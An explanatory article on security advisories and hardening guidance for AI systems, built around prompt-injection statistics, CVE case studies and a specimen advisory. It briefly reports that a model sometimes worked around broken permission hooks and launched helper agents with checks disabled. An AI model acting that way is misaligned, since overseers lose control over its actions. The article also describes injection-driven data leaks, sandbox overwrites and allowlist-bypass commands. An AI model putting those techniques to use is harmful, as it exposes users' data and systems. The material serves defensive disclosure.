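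## What an advisory for an AI system should list

A severity score helps customers decide how soon to act. The rest of the advisory has to show whether they run the affected system and what they should change. Most of the fields are the same as for ordinary software, but several need more detail when the product contains a model.

### Which systems the flaw affects

The identifier comes first because customers search by it. If the flaw has a CVE number, the advisory should give it alongside the supplier's own reference. Many weaknesses in models will never get one, so the supplier's reference has to serve as the identifier.

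The supplier should name the affected component and its exact version. "The AI assistant" is too broad, because the model snapshot (a fixed, usually dated copy of the weights), the system prompt, the filters and the serving software can each change separately.

Suppose a flaw appears only when the October snapshot runs with version 7 of the supplier's system prompt. An operator that wrote its own system prompt may be safe, but it can't tell unless the advisory lists both conditions.

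Even a model's full name may not be precise enough. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, but Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A bug in one of those safeguards would affect only Fable, while a weakness in the weights would affect both. An alias such as "latest" points to whichever snapshot the developer currently recommends, so the advisory should list the snapshot it pointed to on the relevant dates.

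Suppliers probably leave system prompts without version numbers more often than any other layer, because prompts are easy to edit. ETSI recommends that developers log every change to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works, and it allows them to share the log with operators and end-users. With such a log, a supplier can identify the change that introduced a flaw without publishing the prompt.

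The advisory should list the delivery forms the flaw affects, because customers need to respond differently to each. For a packaged product, a range of version numbers is enough. For downloadable weights, the supplier should give the file's cryptographic hash, since copies circulate under new names, and say whether it has tested any retrained versions.

An advisory for a hosted model should give the start and end dates of the exposure, where a software advisory would give version numbers. The customer has nothing to install, but it may need to review past use. If a flaw leaked documents between 3 March and 9 April, for example, the customer needs to work out what its assistant handled in those weeks and perhaps inform the people concerned.

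### What an attacker needs and gains

Preconditions are the circumstances an attack requires. For AI systems, they mostly concern who can put text in front of the model, which tools the operator has connected and whether a user has to act. ETSI's companion guide shows how much they matter. It rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for the same chatbot when it summarises internal documents. This is probably because job applicants write the text in the first case and colleagues in the second.

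A precondition is useful only if the customer can check it. An administrator can look up whether "the attacker must be able to place a file in a folder that the assistant reads" is met, but can't do much with "the attacker must be able to influence the model's context," even though it is accurate.

The supplier should state what data an attacker can get and what actions they can take, such as "can read any file the user can open". Readers can't tell the damage from "prompt injection" alone, because it is the name of a technique. It also helps to separate what an attacker can do to the product as delivered from what they can do once an operator connects email or payments. The supplier should put the severity rating and the inputs used to determine it next to this description.

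### What has happened and what to do

Customers treat a flaw differently once attackers are using it, so the advisory should say whether the supplier has evidence of exploitation. It should also give the date of that statement and say how the supplier checked. The developer of a hosted model can search its own logs, but a developer that released weights cannot see the machines they run on, so its statement of "no known attacks" is much weaker evidence that none have occurred.

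The fix field should name the corrected version and describe what it changes. The description is especially important for a model because a new snapshot can alter answers unrelated to the flaw, and the operator will want to retest its own uses before switching. If the fix only makes attacks less likely to succeed, the supplier should say so and give the attack success rate before and after. If there is no fix, the supplier should say whether it expects to have one.

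An advisory should list interim measures that customers can take immediately. These are compensating controls, meaning measures outside the flawed component that limit the harm while the flaw remains. The supplier should also state the drawbacks of each measure. For example, disconnecting an assistant from email stops an attack that works by sending messages, but it may also remove the feature the customer bought the product for.

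Crediting outside researchers gives them a reason to report privately and helps customers find their technical accounts. The dates of the report, the fix and the publication show how long customers were exposed. The date of the latest change lets customers see whether the advisory has changed since they read it.

### Threats the developer cannot resolve

The guidance above applies to flaws that someone will eventually fix. ETSI provision 5.1.3-2 covers AI security threats that developers can't resolve. Developers must tell operators about these threats so that operators can include them when they work out how someone might attack their systems. Operators must then inform end-users. The communication should describe the risks in detail, their potential impact, and the recommended actions to address or monitor them.

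The wording requires developers to communicate ("shall") but only recommends what the communication should contain ("should"). A developer could therefore meet the requirement with a sentence such as "language models may be vulnerable to prompt injection". That would be nearly useless to an operator who has known this for years and still has to decide whether the assistant may open attachments from strangers.

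ETSI's guide suggests a measure for each of its four example systems:

| System | Unresolved threat | What the guide suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that summarises documents | Indirect prompt injection | Make operators aware, so that they can add measures such as PDF checks and reviews |
| Fraud detection | Evasion (fraudsters shape transactions so that the model misses them) | Notify operators, so that they can monitor inputs for suspicious patterns in real time |
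| Language model provider | Known risks in general | Publish the risks and how to mitigate them in the interface's public documentation |
| Open-access language model | Misuse to generate biased or harmful output | Inform users and recommend usage guidelines or content moderation |

The chatbot example is the most useful because it ties a threat to a specific function. An operator whose chatbot doesn't summarise documents can see that this warning is less relevant to it. But a PDF check can find white text on a white page far more easily than an instruction in ordinary visible prose, and the guide doesn't discuss how much risk remains after the check. None of the four examples includes a figure.

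### How to state the remaining risk as a number

An operator deciding whether to connect an assistant to its mail server needs to know roughly how often attacks succeed. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so this information should in principle be available, but a percentage given without context can be very misleading.

Suppose 1% of injection attempts in a test succeed. If attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 0.99, and 100 in a row fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

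1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works one time in a hundred can therefore be a serious threat to an assistant that reads incoming mail, because an attacker can send many messages.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the risk when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If a model always obeys the planted instruction in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but repeating every attack a hundred times still breaches only that one scenario. The formula can understate the risk when the attacker learns from each failure and rewords the next attempt. However, a supplier that notices the failed attempts may block the sender.

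Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show how large the discrepancy can be. VentureBeat took them from the model's system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had risen to 78.6%.

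If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. The measured rate rose much more slowly, reaching 78.6% after 200 attempts, probably because almost nothing worked in some scenarios. Someone who knew only the 78.6% figure and assumed independence would infer a success rate of about 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the measured 17.8%. The supplier therefore has to measure and publish both figures, because customers can't calculate one from the other.

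With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%, but an operator that builds its own agent on the model may not have those safeguards.

A usable statement of residual risk, then, needs at least the following:

- the test, the number of scenarios in it and what counted as a success;
- the number of attempts, and whether the percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios;
- whether the attacker could adapt after a failure;
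- the model snapshot, the connected tools and the safeguards that were on.

It is easy to overlook whether a percentage counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives about a 56% chance of a breach over 200 independent attempts.

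### What recent system cards disclose

System cards are currently among the most detailed public sources for such numbers. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main results, which look far better than those from February.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
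| Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Browser use, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

The rows for different settings aren't comparable, so the table can't show that computer use became safe between February and July. The two Gray Swan rows are comparable, and the success rate fell by more than half between them.

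If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The true rate could be higher, because the sample isn't random and future attackers will try things that the testers did not. The Decoder also notes that Anthropic's claim of near immunity applies to the model in Anthropic's own software, and that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An operator should still treat prompt injection as an unresolved threat, although a much smaller one than in February.

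In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. That ranking helps a customer choose between models, but deciding what an agent may do requires results for the customer's kind of use. The card has separate sections on coding, computer use and browser use. The November card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

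As advisories, these cards describe the affected model and its configuration well and the size of the risk fairly well, but they give operators less guidance on what to do. Anthropic presents the September card as a set of evaluations made before release, which is sensible for judging a model but leaves operators to work out what to switch off. The June card is 319 pages long, and a small company's administrator won't read that much to learn whether the assistant should be allowed to send mail.

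Information that matters for security can also appear where a security team wouldn't look. In the alignment section of the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission hooks (checks that should stop an agent from acting without approval) and, very rarely, launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An operator that relies on permission checks as its main protection against prompt injection should know this, because 0.01% of a million completions a month is still 100 cases.

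Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opens with a dated list of changes, a practice worth copying in advisories. The list includes a benchmark score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. A supplier that records changes this small could also record a revised attack success rate when someone finds a better attack.

### Anthropic's advisory for Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with a model on the user's own computer. When it starts in a folder, it prompts the user to confirm that they trust the contents. In October 2025 Anthropic disclosed that code in a project could run before the user had done so. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces the notice, which is only a few sentences long.

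Anthropic's advisory handles several fields well. It identifies the affected component as the startup trust dialog, so customers don't look for the fault in the model. It gives a precondition any user can understand, which is that someone has to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. It also tells customers with automatic updates that they already have the fix, and it credits the researcher who reported the flaw. GCVE's *Claude Code can execute commands prior to the startup trust dialog* (2025) also lists the inputs used to calculate the severity score, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives as 8.7 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0.

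The text advises people who update by hand to install the latest version. That is good advice for an individual, but it is awkward for a company that approves each version before staff can use it and so needs to know the minimum safe version. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public CVE list, gives that version as 1.0.111.

Anthropic attributes the flaw to a bug in how it implemented the dialog, which explains almost nothing. Its notice about a similar flaw the following month was more useful. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reproduces that notice, in which Anthropic explains that configuration files for Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, could run code when Claude Code checked Yarn's version. Customers without Yarn could tell they were safe, and those with it knew which files to inspect.

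The October notice also lacks an interim measure. It needed one more sentence advising customers not to start the tool in a folder from a stranger until they had installed the update, which is an obvious measure given the precondition.

The field for evidence of exploitation needs a date because the evidence can change after publication. MITRE's record listed exploitation as "none" on 3 October 2025, the day it was published. On 23 October, vuln.today's *Claude Code CVE-2025-59536* (2025) recorded public exploit code. Public exploit code doesn't prove that anyone has used it, and MITRE's entry was correct when published, but a customer who read "none" in November would have underestimated the danger.

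### Drupal's advisory for its AI module

Drupal is open-source software for building websites. On 2 September 2026 its security team published SA-CONTRIB-2026-119, titled *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), about an add-on module that provides a chatbot. The flaw is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. In this case, the attacker plants instructions in the site's editorial content, the model follows them and writes the script into its answer, and the module displays the answer without sanitizing it.

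The version field is exact. It covers everything before 1.3.13, and 1.4.0 up to but not including 1.4.8. Drupal rates the flaw 10 out of 25, "moderately critical", and shows each judgement behind the total:

| Factor | Drupal's judgement |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of access | Complex or highly specific |
| Permissions the attacker needs | Administrator |
| Damage to confidentiality | Some non-public data gets out |
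| Damage to integrity | An attacker can change some data |
| Exploitation | Theoretical, with no public exploit code |
| Sites at risk | Only those with uncommon configurations |

A customer who disagrees with the total can see which factor they dispute. The last factor is also a precondition, since the flaw requires structured results and a legacy agent setup. Administrators can check whether their system uses both, if they recognise the terms.

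The fix changes how the module handles the model's answer. An attacker who can edit content may still be able to make the chatbot follow instructions, but any script in the answer no longer runs in the reader's browser. This is the right place for a patch, because programmers know how to clean text before displaying it. An advisory like this should state that the fix doesn't cover prompt injection, or customers will assume it does.

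Drupal's earlier notices suggest that the problem recurs. In December 2025, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025) reported that the same module did not sufficiently filter the model's responses. The following July, *AI SEO/GEO Analyzer* (2026) described much the same failure in a different module. Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) reports that the AI module received eight more advisories on 28 October 2026, one of them critical, and advises treating AI output as untrusted.

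The July notice lists as a mitigating factor that prompt injection is non-deterministic and may fail on any given attempt. This offers little reassurance without a success rate and a limit on attempts. The module sends a page's comments to the model along with the page, so on a site with open comments, an attacker whose first injection fails can post another comment.

### A specimen advisory

The following advisory is for an invented product, Larkfield Summariser, which summarises documents for office staff. Larkfield sells it as a hosted service and as a package that customers install. The advisory covers a flaw that Larkfield can patch and a threat that Larkfield can't resolve.

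**Part A: the summary page can send document text to an attacker**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LS-2026-014. CVE number pending. |
| Component | The page that displays summaries |
| Affected versions | Installed package: 5.0.0 to 5.3.1, with any model snapshot. Hosted service: 3 August to 12 November 2026. Larkfield does not supply the weights separately. |
| Problem | The page loads images from any web address. Instructions hidden in a document can make the model write an image address that contains text from other documents. When the page loads the image, the reader's browser sends that text to the attacker. |
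| Preconditions | An outsider can place a document in a folder that the assistant reads, and a user opens a summary covering that document and others. |
| What an attacker gains | Text from the other documents in the same summary. The attacker cannot change or delete files. |
| Severity | High, 7.4 under CVSS 3.1: network attack, low complexity, no privileges, user interaction, changed scope, high damage to confidentiality, none to integrity or availability. Larkfield chose low complexity because an attacker can submit many documents. |
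| Exploitation | On 16 November an automated search of summaries on the hosted service found no such image addresses. Larkfield cannot inspect installed packages. |
| Fix | Version 5.3.2 no longer loads outside images. The hosted service has had this change since 12 November. The model is the same, so answers will not change. |
| Until you update | Turn off "Show external images" in the administration menu. Summaries will lose linked logos and charts. |
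| Looking back | Search saved summaries from the affected period for image addresses outside your own domain. |
| Credit | An outside researcher who asked to remain anonymous |
| Dates | Report: 2 November 2026. Hosted fix: 12 November. Package update and advisory: 17 November. Last change: none. |

**Part B: the model can obey instructions inside documents**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LS-T-03. No CVE number. |
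| Status | Unresolved. Larkfield has no fix and does not expect one soon. Version 5.3.2 does not remove this threat. |
| Affected versions | All versions, model snapshots and delivery forms |
| Risk | The model can mistake text in a document for an instruction and carry it out. |
| Potential impact | A summary may leave out or falsify a passage. If you have connected email, the assistant may send document text to an outsider. |
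| Test | 200 document scenarios on 11 November 2026, with the snapshot of 20 October. Success means that the model carried out the planted instruction. |
| Result with filter 3.2 on | One attempt: 3 scenarios (1.5%). Up to 100 attempts by an attacker who rewords after each failure: 44 scenarios (22%). |
| Result with the filter off | One attempt: 9 scenarios (4.5%). Up to 100 attempts: 82 scenarios (41%). |
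| Recommended action | Let the assistant draft email but not send it. Summarise outsiders' documents separately from your own. |
| What to monitor | Drafts addressed to people your organisation has never written to |
| Notice for end-users | "A document can contain hidden instructions that distort its summary. Read the original before you pay or sign anything." |
| Next review | With the next model snapshot, or by 17 February 2027 |

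Parts A and B have separate identifiers even though they describe one attack, in which the hidden instruction in Part B triggers the leak in Part A. If a supplier published a single notice, customers would install version 5.3.2, mark the notice as done and leave the email connection as it was. With separate identifiers, the update closes LS-2026-014, but LS-T-03 stays open in the customer's records.

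Part B also includes a one-sentence warning that the operator can forward to its staff unchanged. ETSI makes operators responsible for informing end-users, but the supplier understands the threat better and can write the warning once for all operators.

### How much detail to publish

Suppliers may object that such an advisory gives attackers instructions. The danger is greatest just after a fix comes out, when anyone can read the advisory but many customers haven't updated.

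Keeping an advisory vague gives customers limited protection. Anthropic revealed almost nothing about the cause of the Claude Code flaw, yet public exploit code appeared within 20 days. A fuller description might have shortened that interval, and a single case is not conclusive. But when customers install the software themselves, anyone can obtain the old and new versions and compare them to see what the developer changed. The customer's administrator rarely has time to do this, and so is the person most likely to depend on the advisory.

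A supplier can avoid much of the conflict by separating the circumstances of an attack from the method. Customers need to know the affected versions, the preconditions, the possible damage and the signs to look for. They usually don't need a working attack, such as the exact hidden text that fooled the model. The supplier of a hosted product can disclose more once it has repaired its servers, but the same attack may still work on a competitor's product, so the supplier should tell the competitor first.

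Sometimes an advisory can't tell customers how to protect themselves without revealing the attack. Larkfield's advice to turn off external images reveals most of the attack, but without it customers can't protect themselves before they update. If a fix is a few days away and nobody seems to be using the flaw, it is reasonable to hold the notice until the fix is ready. Once attackers are using the flaw, withholding the notice mainly keeps the information from customers.

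Delaying disclosure is less useful when a threat is unresolved, because there is no fix for customers to install in the meantime. Attackers already know that prompt injection exists. The supplier should still withhold attack wordings that currently work, since publishing them would save attackers effort, and blocking those wordings would do little against the next variation. It can share them under a confidentiality agreement with operators that ask for them to test their own filters.

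Whether to list attack success rates is harder to decide, but publishing them helps operators considerably more than it helps attackers. A table of rates shows attackers which use of a model is weakest, but they can find that out by trying, and they need only one success. An operator would have to run hundreds of scenarios many times to get equally reliable figures, and most can't afford to.

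## Hardening guidance: what the customer is told to set up

A hardening guide also has to help against attacks that nobody has described yet, so its author should start from what an attacker needs rather than from a list of known flaws.

An attack that makes the email assistant forward ten messages to an outsider works only if a hostile message reaches the model, the model obeys it, the assistant has a tool that can send mail, nothing blocks the outgoing mail, and the mailbox holds something worth stealing. The developer can't guarantee that the model will ignore the hostile instruction, but the operator can address every other condition.

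| Measure | Effect on an attack | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off unused functions, such as image input | Removes that route into the model | Staff can't submit scans or screenshots |
| Separate trusted from untrusted text | Makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction | Little in the simple form, a lot in the strict form |
| Give tools and data connections the least privilege | Limits the damage | People have to do some tasks themselves |
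| Run the system in a sandbox | Limits the damage to the machine and network | The agent can't reach some files and sites that it needs |
| Keep passwords and keys away from the model | Removes the chance to steal them through the model | More work to set up |
| Limit the rate of requests and actions | Reduces the attacker's attempts and the size of a loss | Busy, honest users sometimes hit the limit |
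| Require human approval | Stops a harmful action if the reviewer recognises it | Delay, and reviewers who stop reading |
| Keep logs | Shortens the time until somebody notices | Storage, and a new store of confidential text |
| Use a safe model file format | Removes the danger of code hidden in the weights file | Someone may have to convert older models |
| Check the hash of the weights | Detects an altered copy | A few minutes per download |

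Even the measures that remove something do so only in one operator's installation. A model without image input still obeys instructions in text.

### What the model reads

An attacker can hide an instruction in a picture as faint lettering, which a text filter will miss. An office that never gives its assistant pictures can prevent this kind of attack by switching off image input, without losing anything it uses. The same applies to web browsing and file uploads. A guide should therefore list every kind of input the product accepts, including those that few customers use.

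The simplest way to separate trusted from untrusted text is to put labels around each document and tell the model to treat the contents as material to read. Developers can train models to follow these labels, which lowers the attack success rate. But an attacker can imitate a label, because it is only text.

A stricter design uses two models. The reading model processes the supplier's invoice but has no tools, and it may return only an invoice number, a date and an amount. Ordinary code checks the form of each value and passes it to the acting model, which drafts the payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't pass through a field that accepts only digits. However, an attacker can still make the reading model report a wrong amount, and the design doesn't suit work that depends on free text, such as answering a complaint.

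### What the model can do

Least privilege means each tool gets only the access its task requires. Ideally, an assistant works with the permissions of the employee using it, so that a trainee can't obtain the director's files by asking for them.

An assistant can leak data to an outsider only if it can both read something confidential and send something out. The outgoing channel can be easy to miss. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, a list of flaws found by that security company, reports that the web search tool in Qodo Gen, a coding assistant, ran without asking the user, so an attacker could use it to send the contents of project files to an outside server. An operator who had disconnected email would have thought the assistant couldn't send anything out. A guide should name every function that can send data out, so that operators know which ones to close off.

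A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can use. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH keys* describes the sandbox in NemoClaw, the company's package for running the OpenClaw agent. The agent can write only to its own folder, a temporary folder and a null device, which discards whatever it receives. System folders are read-only, and the agent can't change these limits once the sandbox exists.

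Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran the agent's commands in a sandbox by default and allowed each command to write to its working folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) records that before version 3.0 the agent could choose that folder. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore name a sensitive folder, overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, and run later commands outside the sandbox. The flaw was critical, but it was an ordinary programming mistake that Cursor could fix, so the sandbox is still a firmer barrier than the model's training.

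Passwords and access keys don't belong in the system prompt or in any file the model can read, because the model may repeat them. HiddenLayer found that Windsurf, another coding tool, could follow instructions in a project file, read a configuration file of the kind that often holds keys, and put its contents into a web request. It is safer for the surrounding program to add the key after the model has chosen an action. The model can then use the mail account without holding its password, but it can still misuse the account, so the operator needs to limit what the account may do.

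Rate limits matter because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from about 63% to about 10%. Limiting each user's requests won't reduce the number of attempts against an email assistant, because the attacker isn't a user and can write from many addresses. The operator has to limit the assistant's actions, for example to five messages a day to people the company has never written to. This also limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

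### Approval by a person, and logs

Human approval works only if the reviewer sees exactly what the agent is about to do. "Send the summary?" is a poor prompt if it doesn't show the recipient's address. Approval requests also have to be rare enough that people keep reading them. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day, so developers usually add an allowlist of commands it can run without asking.

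A recurring fault in allowlists is that the program that checks a command can interpret it differently from the program that runs it. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes five advisories from four days in October in which the tool checked something other than what it then ran. In one, Roo Code was given the command `>&echo touch /tmp/file`. It stripped the first two characters as an output setting and was left with `echo`, a harmless command that prints text. Bash, which ran the command, took `echo` as the name of an output file and executed `touch`, which creates a file. An attacker could replace `touch` with a destructive command.

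Cursor had a similar bug. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) shows how permission to list files could become permission to delete them. HiddenLayer reported the bug on 29 July 2025, and Cursor confirmed a fix on 5 November. Cursor added that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox. This advice belongs in a hardening guide, because many customers would mistake a list of permitted commands for a security boundary. But Cursor offered the sandbox only on macOS at the time and was still building it for Windows and Linux, so many customers who needed the advice couldn't follow it.

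Approval also fails when no user is present. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks before it starts extra tools (MCP servers) that a project's own files define. When a script runs it without a user, it loads them without asking, according to the Anthropic documentation that KIberblick cites. Refusing to load them would be safer but would break automated jobs that depend on them. A company that has Claude Code review outsiders' code automatically needs to know about this exception, and can block individual servers in the settings.

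Logs don't prevent incidents, so their value depends on whether someone reads them or sets up an alert, and on whether they show which document the model had read just before it acted. Without that document record, an investigator can see that the assistant sent a strange message but not why. Since prompts and answers often contain personal data, the log needs access rules at least as strict as those for the mailbox.

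### Model files and hash checks

Pickle, a Python format long used for model weights, can carry malicious code. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and their labels, with no executable code. In its October 2025 supply-chain guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends such formats, or a loading option that accepts only weights, and says they rarely have significant downsides. These measures don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves, or against the separate program code that customers must allow to run for some models.

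To check a hash, the customer runs a hash function such as SHA-256 on the downloaded file and compares the resulting 64-character string with the developer's. Changing a single byte of the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. ETSI provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify that the components are authentic.

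A hash check fails if an attacker can replace the hash along with the file. A developer should publish the two in separate places, or sign the hash with a key kept elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, from a preview of its documentation, gives an example. The OpenClaw sandbox image includes a hash of the agent's configuration file, but by default the hash belongs to the same account as the sandbox, so an agent that altered the configuration could alter the hash too. NVIDIA states that this hash is not tamper-proof and that a mismatch doesn't prevent start-up.

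Software can also display a hash without checking it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a September flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Add-on marketplaces recorded the hash of the version reviewers had approved. The four tools requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it. A customer who had followed the advice to install only pinned versions was still open to attack.

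The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a matching hash verifies data only against the source and does not reveal changes made before publication. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer's published hash will still match the poisoned model. If the operator retrains the model or compresses it to fit a smaller machine, the published hash no longer applies. The operator then has to compute a new one and keep a register of approved files, which the Centre recommends in any case.

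### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A guide for a hosted model can leave out most of this advice about files, but it has to explain settings on servers the customer will never see. Customers who download the weights need guidance on jobs that the developer of a hosted model does itself.

| Subject | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Nothing for the customer to check | Check the hash and format, and open the file first on an isolated machine |
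| Version | Choose a dated snapshot and test the next one before switching | Record which files the organisation has approved |
| Filters | Which ones are on, and which the operator can change | Which ones the developer used in its tests, and where to get them |
| Access | Give each application its own key, with a spending limit | Put a login in front of the server and keep it off the public internet |
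| Logs | What the developer keeps, and for how long | The operator has to record everything itself |
| Tools and approval | The operator's job | The operator's job |

The word "sandbox" can be confusing because it can refer to two kinds of isolation. An operator who downloads model weights needs to isolate the program that loads them, in case the file contains malicious code. An operator who runs an agent needs to isolate the commands that the model issues. A coding tool that uses a hosted model needs only the second kind, while an agent that runs downloaded weights on the operator's own server needs both.

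Suppliers of weights are most likely to neglect the filter row. If a developer measured a 1.5% attack success rate with a filter that it doesn't distribute, the operator has no reason to expect the same rate.

### Government guides and developers' documents

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with other US agencies and partners in four countries, set the pattern for official advice. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud. It advises them to run the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, restrict who can open the weights, store a hash of every release, log inputs and outputs, and test each new model version fully before using it. It also advises them to require a threat model from the developer, which analyses how someone might attack the system. This is still good advice for anyone who runs downloadable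 weights.

The 2024 guide excludes organisations that only use systems deployed by others, which rules out most customers of hosted models. It also mentions prompt injection as one kind of bad input that validation and sanitisation can reduce. This view was common in 2024, but it offers little help to an operator whose assistant has to read whatever strangers send.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued the October 2025 guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. It covers the supply chain in more depth, including poisoned data, malware hidden in model weights and the security of outside providers. It also warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify, and refers readers to other publications for language models and agents. Neither guide estimates how much any measure reduces successful attacks, so an operator with a small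 budget can't tell from them what to do first.

In spring 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended limiting agents to lower-risk, non-sensitive tasks until standards mature, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. This limits damage more reliably than any setting, but it is also the most restrictive option, because many companies buy an agent to work on confidential code or correspondence. The next day, the French AI company Mistral released a cloud coding agent and a work assistant with planned connections to email, Jira and Slack. Customers who buy such products have already decided against CISA's advice and need to know how to set them up.

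Developers' own documents explain better what to set up because they can name the setting. NVIDIA lists the exact folders that an agent can write to. But file limits don't stop an agent from sending out the project it is working on, so a customer also needs network rules. The Claude Code documentation lists the situations in which the tool doesn't ask for permission, but the user has to know that running it from a script counts as one of them.

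For the web version of its coding agent, Mistral lists possible sources of hostile text, including repository files, command output, web pages and review comments. The list is unusually useful for deciding what to let an agent read. The accompanying mitigations are weaker. One is an activity stream that shows all commands and file changes, where a user may spot something odd, but only after the command has run. Another is GitHub's own protections, such as required reviews, which can keep a bad change out of the finished product but can't protect a secret the agent has already read.

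### Mistral Vibe's automatic approvals

All these documents rely on the customer to change at least one setting. The argument for secure defaults is that many customers won't, and that defaults protect even those who don't read the manual.

Mistral Vibe is a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. It asks for permission first, except for commands it classifies as safe. On 11 September 2026, HiddenLayer published six flaws in how Vibe determined when to ask. In one, CVE-2026-87988, Vibe automatically approved 31 commands newly added to its list of supposedly read-only commands, without checking which files they opened. The agent could therefore read files anywhere on the computer, although users expected it to stay in the project folder.

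The flaw was in the default behavior. An instruction hidden in a project could cause the agent to open the user's private keys without asking the user, though getting the keys to the attacker would take a further step. A hardening guide that advised users to leave command approval on would not have helped, because approval was already on.

Another of the six flaws involves a second kind of bad default. When Vibe's parser, which breaks a command into pieces, couldn't process some of the syntax, Vibe could approve the command without inspecting that part. A program that can't determine whether something is safe should ask the user, even though this means more interruptions.

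HiddenLayer's summaries mention no fixed version and no reply from Mistral. On 12 September, the day after they appeared, Mistral released version 2.25.4. According to KIberblick, this version fixed a closely related flaw, in which a command hidden inside a quoted value got past the same kind of check. The advisory for that flaw came out a month later. Mistral's *Security advisories* says the company publishes notices for vulnerabilities that can require customers to review something or act. The automatic approvals meet that description, since a user who ran the agent on a stranger's project would want to know which keys to replace.

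Vibe had earlier flaws that made it run code without being asked. Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution* describes one that the security company reported in December 2025, in which Vibe executed tools stored in a project folder as soon as it started there. Before version 2.23.3, a setting in a project's Git folder could also make Vibe run an attacker's command, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail*. Other companies' coding agents have had similar flaws. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counts eight flaws involving Git settings across seven coding agents, and four of the flaws were unpatched at publication. Anthropic's list of safe commands for Claude Code was too broad, which let Claude Code read a file and send it over the network without confirmation. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-55284* notes that users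 with automatic updates received the fix without doing anything.

Instructions can fail even when customers follow them. The vLLM library has an option to refuse program code that comes with a model. Security Unlocked's *The mental model is the vulnerability* reports that two files in vLLM allowed the code even when this option was on. HiddenLayer reports that in ChromaDB, a database often used with language models, the access-control component in all the official examples didn't check which customer's data a permission covered. Copying these examples gave one customer's users access to another's data.

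If strict defaults make an agent ask for approval of every action, users may turn approval off altogether, which leaves them worse off than a sensible allowlist would. The best default is probably to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only before an action that reaches outside it, such as sending a message or opening a file elsewhere. A customer who needs to give the agent more access can then allow one route out of the sandbox at a time.

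### What developers do with flagged models

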